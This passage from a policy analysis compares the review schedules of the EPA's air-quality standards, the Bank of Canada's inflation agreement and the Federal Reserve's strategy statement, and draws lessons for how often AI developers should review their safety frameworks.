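| Ozone | December 2020 | 5.2 | Unchanged |
| Fine particles | September 2006 | 9.2 | Tightened |
| Fine particles | December 2012 | 6.2 | Tightened |
| Fine particles | December 2020 | 8.0 | Unchanged |
| Fine particles | February 2024 | 3.2 | Tightened, outside the cycle |

The EPA finished all six scheduled reviews late, five of them by more than a year. Reviews of each pollutant were 7.8 years apart on average. In practice, the five-year period starts when the last review is completed, so each delay also pushes back every later review. Between 1997 and 2020, the EPA reviewed each standard three times, rather than the four times it would have if it had kept to schedule.

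If an AI developer required to review its safety framework every year were late by the same proportion, its reviews would be almost 19 months apart. A developer releasing one model every two months would then release about nine models between reviews instead of six.

### Lawsuits that set the dates

The Clean Air Act lets private parties sue the EPA over an overdue review, but they can obtain only a deadline for the agency's decision, not a particular limit. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court asked to order deadline for action on overdue smog standards* describes a request by health and environmental groups for a deadline on an ozone review that had been due in March 2013. The groups called legal action a last resort but expected the delay to continue without it. The court set a deadline of 1 October 2015, and the EPA issued the new standard that day.

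Earlier lawsuits had also set the dates of the 2006, 2008 and 2012 decisions, so litigation determined the timetable for four of the six scheduled reviews. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint* (2022) concerned overdue reviews of secondary standards, which protect things like crops and ecosystems. The EPA finished those reviews in December 2024.

Enforcing a schedule through lawsuits can skew an agency's priorities. Yeatman (2014) argues that the EPA has far more deadlines than it has the resources to meet. Whoever sues then decides which duty the agency performs first, even if another matters more for health.

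More seriously, by April 2026 the EPA was overdue on reviews of five of the six pollutants. It had last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011, lead in 2016, nitrogen oxides in 2018, sulfur dioxide in 2019 and ozone in 2020. Yet Jenner & Block found no pending suit to force any of these reviews. Environmental groups normally bring such suits, but they expected the current administration to reach conclusions they would dislike, so they preferred to keep the old standards.

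A right to sue therefore enforces a review only while someone who holds it wants the review to happen. Likewise, AI watchdogs might have little reason to complain about a missed annual review if they expect the company to use the review to loosen a threshold.

### The scientific committee

An independent committee of scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, has advised the EPA on these standards since 1977. Most of its members come from universities and private research institutes, and panels of specialists on each pollutant support them. The EPA can reject the committee's advice but has to explain why. The Congressional Research Service describes the committee as "sharply critical" of several decisions from the 2006–2008 round. The committee had recommended an ozone limit no higher than 0.070 parts per million, but the EPA chose 0.075. The EPA lowered the limit to 0.070 in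 2015.

The committee made the reviews harder to fake, though it did not make them punctual. Anyone, including a judge, could compare the EPA's decision with published advice from people who didn't work for the agency. No AI developer's framework has an equivalent. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports and published its disagreements, but it advises on the risks of particular models rather than on what the thresholds should be.

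The committee is less independent than it looks, because the head of the EPA appoints its members. New leadership at the agency dismissed the entire committee in 2021 and again in 2025.

### Hurrying a review, and reopening one

In 2018, the EPA's leadership decided to finish the ozone and particle reviews by the end of 2020. It disbanded the specialist panel on particles and did not appoint one for ozone, although the main committee said it lacked some of the necessary expertise. The EPA met its target and left both standards unchanged. The 2020 ozone review is the most punctual in the table but among those with the least scientific advice. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in 2024, when it said a three-month testing deadline had led its staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

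The next administration reopened the particle standard in 2021 instead of waiting for 2025, and in February 2024 it cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The cut came just over three years after the previous decision, much faster than any scheduled review. But the revision may not last. After another change of government, the EPA stopped defending the rule in court and asked the court to strike it down, which would restore the 2012 limit. It argued that its predecessors had skipped the thorough review the law requires. As of April 2026, the court had not ruled.

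Ozone is an example of the opposite problem, in which a fixed review date becomes a reason to postpone a correction. In 2009, the EPA reopened the standard it had issued the year before, and by 2011 the agency was ready to tighten the standard. President Barack Obama asked it to withdraw the proposal, partly because the next scheduled review was due in 2013. The EPA missed that date and finished the review in October 2015.

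These cases show that even a five-year cycle written into law has not kept the timing of reviews separate from politics. They don't show that off-cycle revisions are worse, since the 2024 limit was stricter and EPA staff had reached it with the committee's advice.

### The Bank of Canada's expiring agreement

The Bank of Canada sets interest rates independently but shares responsibility for its inflation target with the federal government. The two have renewed their agreement on the target every five years since 2001. The agreement has an end date, unlike the EPA's standards, which stay in force however late a review is. The version published in December 2021 ran until 31 December 2026 (Bank of Canada, 2021), so without a renewal the bank would have entered 2027 with no agreed target.

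The Bank of Canada and the government announced their next inflation-target agreement on 5 November 2026, 56 days before the old one ended (Bank of Canada, 2026). The previous renewal had come 18 days before its deadline. In 2016 the two sides had also kept the target at 2%, the middle of a range from 1% to 3%, as Global News reported at the time.

Outsiders knew well in advance what the review would cover. In August 2025, the bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, announced that it would not reconsider the 2% target, according to CP24 (2025). The bank's researchers instead studied how to respond to more frequent supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing costs feed into it, according to the bank's page *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*. The bank discussed its early research with outside experts in October 2025. In June 2026, it published the results of a public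 consultation, summarised in CP24's *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026).

Ideally, the Bank of Canada would have published the review's key findings before the renewal. Its *2027-2031 Monetary Policy Framework* (2026), which sets them out, appeared on 24 November, 19 days after the renewal. Readers had seen many of the individual research papers by then, but they could not comment on the bank's overall conclusions before the decision. A sceptic could also say that a review is easy to finish on time if it excludes the most important question.

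Still, the target was left unchanged at two renewals when inflation was above the permitted range. On the day of the 2021 renewal, when inflation was almost 5%, Macklem acknowledged "elevated inflation" (*Opening statement by Tiff Macklem*, 2021). In September 2026 it was 3.1%, just outside the range (The Canadian Press, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*, 2026). Raising the target would have made the bank's record look better in both years, much as raising a capability threshold helps a company whose model has just crossed it. Instead, the bank raised interest rates on 28 October 2026, eight days before the renewal. It did not wait for the review to finish, because the framework sets the goal and lets the bank decide eight times a year how to pursue it.

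### The Federal Reserve's voluntary schedule

The Federal Reserve is a closer match for an AI developer because it wrote its own review clause. Its rate-setting committee first adopted a statement of its strategy in 2012. In the *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy*, the committee says it intends to consider adjustments every January and to hold a thorough public review "roughly every 5 years". Nobody can sue if the committee is late with either.

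*A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019–20 review, which ended on 27 August 2020, as the first formal, public one. The Federal Reserve announced the second in November 2024 and published the revised statement on 22 August 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). In between, the committee discussed the review at five consecutive meetings and reported the discussions in its minutes (Federal Reserve, *2025 Review*, 2025). The review also included ten public events around the country, with videos and summaries online (Reeve, *The Federal Reserve's 2025 Monetary Policy Framework Review*, 2025), and a two-day research conference in May. As in Canada, the 2% inflation goal was not a focus.

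### The 2020 framework meets high inflation

The Federal Reserve's 2020 revision soon ran into trouble. Inflation had been below 2% for most of the previous decade, so the Fed decided that after long periods of low inflation it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. It also decided to respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level instead of "deviations" in either direction, so a very strong job market would no longer be a reason, by itself, to raise interest rates. In September 2020 its policy committee went further and promised to keep rates near zero until employment had recovered and inflation was on course to exceed 2%.

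The Federal Reserve wrote its revised strategy for the low inflation of the 2010s, but the strategy was in force during a period of high inflation. Inflation passed 2% in March 2021, seven months after the revision. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in March 2022, when inflation was above 6%. Inflation went on to reach a 40-year high, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026).

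The damage the framework did is harder to measure. The economists Christina Romer and David Romer concluded in 2024 that it had contributed to the Federal Reserve's delay in raising rates. But the Bank of Canada, which had no such strategy, began raising rates only two weeks earlier than the Federal Reserve. CCentral reported that its senior deputy governor, Carolyn Rogers, has since said its models underestimated the effect of the supply shock. Both banks misread the inflation, so the framework can explain only part of the Federal Reserve's delay.

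The Federal Reserve could have fixed the statement in any January instead of waiting until 2025, but it reaffirmed the 2020 wording in 2022, 2023 and 2024. An event-triggered review might not have helped in 2021 either, because the same people who expected inflation to fade would have conducted it. A review corrects a rule only if the reviewers can see what is wrong with it, which is a good reason to include outsiders.

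From March 2022, leaving the text unchanged did little further harm, because the framework allowed the committee to raise interest rates, which it did eleven times by July 2023. The scheduled review then removed the strategy of aiming for inflation above 2% and the language on shortfalls. Hrung (2025), in *The Federal Reserve's monetary policy framework*, finds the new statement more flexible and suited to a wider range of economic conditions. The fixed cycle produced a considered correction, but it came almost four and a half years after inflation had passed the target.

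The Federal Reserve's statement contains broad principles, while a safety framework contains operative rules, such as the threshold at which a model needs stronger security. If the threshold is wrong, staff who follow the framework will make the wrong decision about every model until somebody corrects it. They can avoid this only if they are free to do more than the text requires, as OpenAI did with Astra.

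### A new chairman's review in 2026

On 17 June 2026, ten months after the second review ended, the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced five task forces, including one on how the Federal Reserve understands and responds to inflation. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), Warsh calls a change in leadership "a natural and timely opportunity" to review current practices. No clause in the statement required this review, so it was ad hoc.

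Warsh still accepted some limits. The Fed put outside experts in charge of the task forces and had them report to the whole rate-setting committee (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (Rugaber, 2026) cites observers who thought Warsh wanted to persuade colleagues rather than impose changes on them. An AI company's chief executive who wants a new safety framework may have fewer people to persuade.

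Warsh also ruled out revisiting the 2% goal until the Federal Reserve had shown it could meet that goal. Inflation had been above 2% for more than five years, so a higher target would have looked like an excuse. An AI developer could likewise refuse to loosen any threshold that one of its current models has crossed. The committee kept making decisions while the task forces were at work, and it raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026).

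### Why some schedules held

| | EPA | Bank of Canada | Federal Reserve | AI developer's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the date | Statute | Agreement that expires | Its own promise | Its own promise, if any |
| Can outsiders force a review? | Yes, in court | No | No | No |
| Outside expertise | Committee required by law | Invited experts and public consultation | Invited experts and public events | Reviewers the company chooses, if any |
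| Agenda published beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Who must agree to a change? | The EPA, subject to the courts | The bank and the government | The rate-setting committee | The company's leadership or board |
| Punctuality | Usually late | On time | On time | Often impossible to check |

The EPA has the strongest legal duty to review on schedule but the worst record of doing so, partly because its reviews involve so much work. Each one covers a large body of medical research and ends in a rule that may cost industry billions of dollars, so the agency expects to defend every step in court. The central banks' reviews of their own strategies produced a few pages of text and left their most contentious number alone. An AI developer's review is similar in size to the central banks', so lack of time is a poor excuse for missing an annual date.

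The incentives are less similar. A central bank doesn't earn more by choosing a looser target, though its leaders may face political pressure to choose one. It also depends on its reputation, because if people stop believing that it will control inflation, they raise prices and wages in advance, which makes its job harder. That gives central bankers a practical reason to keep even small promises they are later tempted to break. A company that misses a review suffers some embarrassment, as xAI did in 2025, but its models work as well as before.

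The two conditions in the table that a private developer most clearly lacks are an outside party that can compel a review and one that must consent to a change. It can't create either alone, although a fixed-term agreement with a regulator would come close to the Canadian arrangement. It could copy the other conditions with little effort. OpenAI gave outsiders some warning by announcing its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework before it had a new text, but it didn't publish a date or a list of questions.

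### Five years is too long for AI

These cycles are too long for AI developers' safety frameworks. A five-year cycle ending now would have begun in December 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and almost two years before the first safety framework. OpenAI reworded its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in April 2025 and had a model that exceeded it 16 months later. A five-year schedule would have included no review in those 16 months, and an annual schedule would have included only one.

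Air-quality rules also differ from AI safety frameworks in how their subject matter changes. Ozone affects the lungs now as it did in 1997, and each EPA review mostly adds to what scientists know about it. A review of a safety framework has to deal with both new knowledge and models with new capabilities. A late air-quality review can cause many deaths by prolonging exposure to a known pollutant, but the EPA's standard still covers the right substance. A list of AI risks can become incomplete within a year, as Meta's did.

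The main lesson central banks offer AI developers is to separate setting goals from making routine decisions. Central banks fix their goal for years and adjust interest rates about every six weeks, so they make around 40 rate decisions between framework reviews. A developer could likewise change its thresholds only at scheduled reviews while letting staff add safeguards to any model immediately. However, developers' decisions about models inside the company are much harder for outsiders to see. Central banks announce and explain each rate decision the same day, and anyone can compare the result with published inflation figures.
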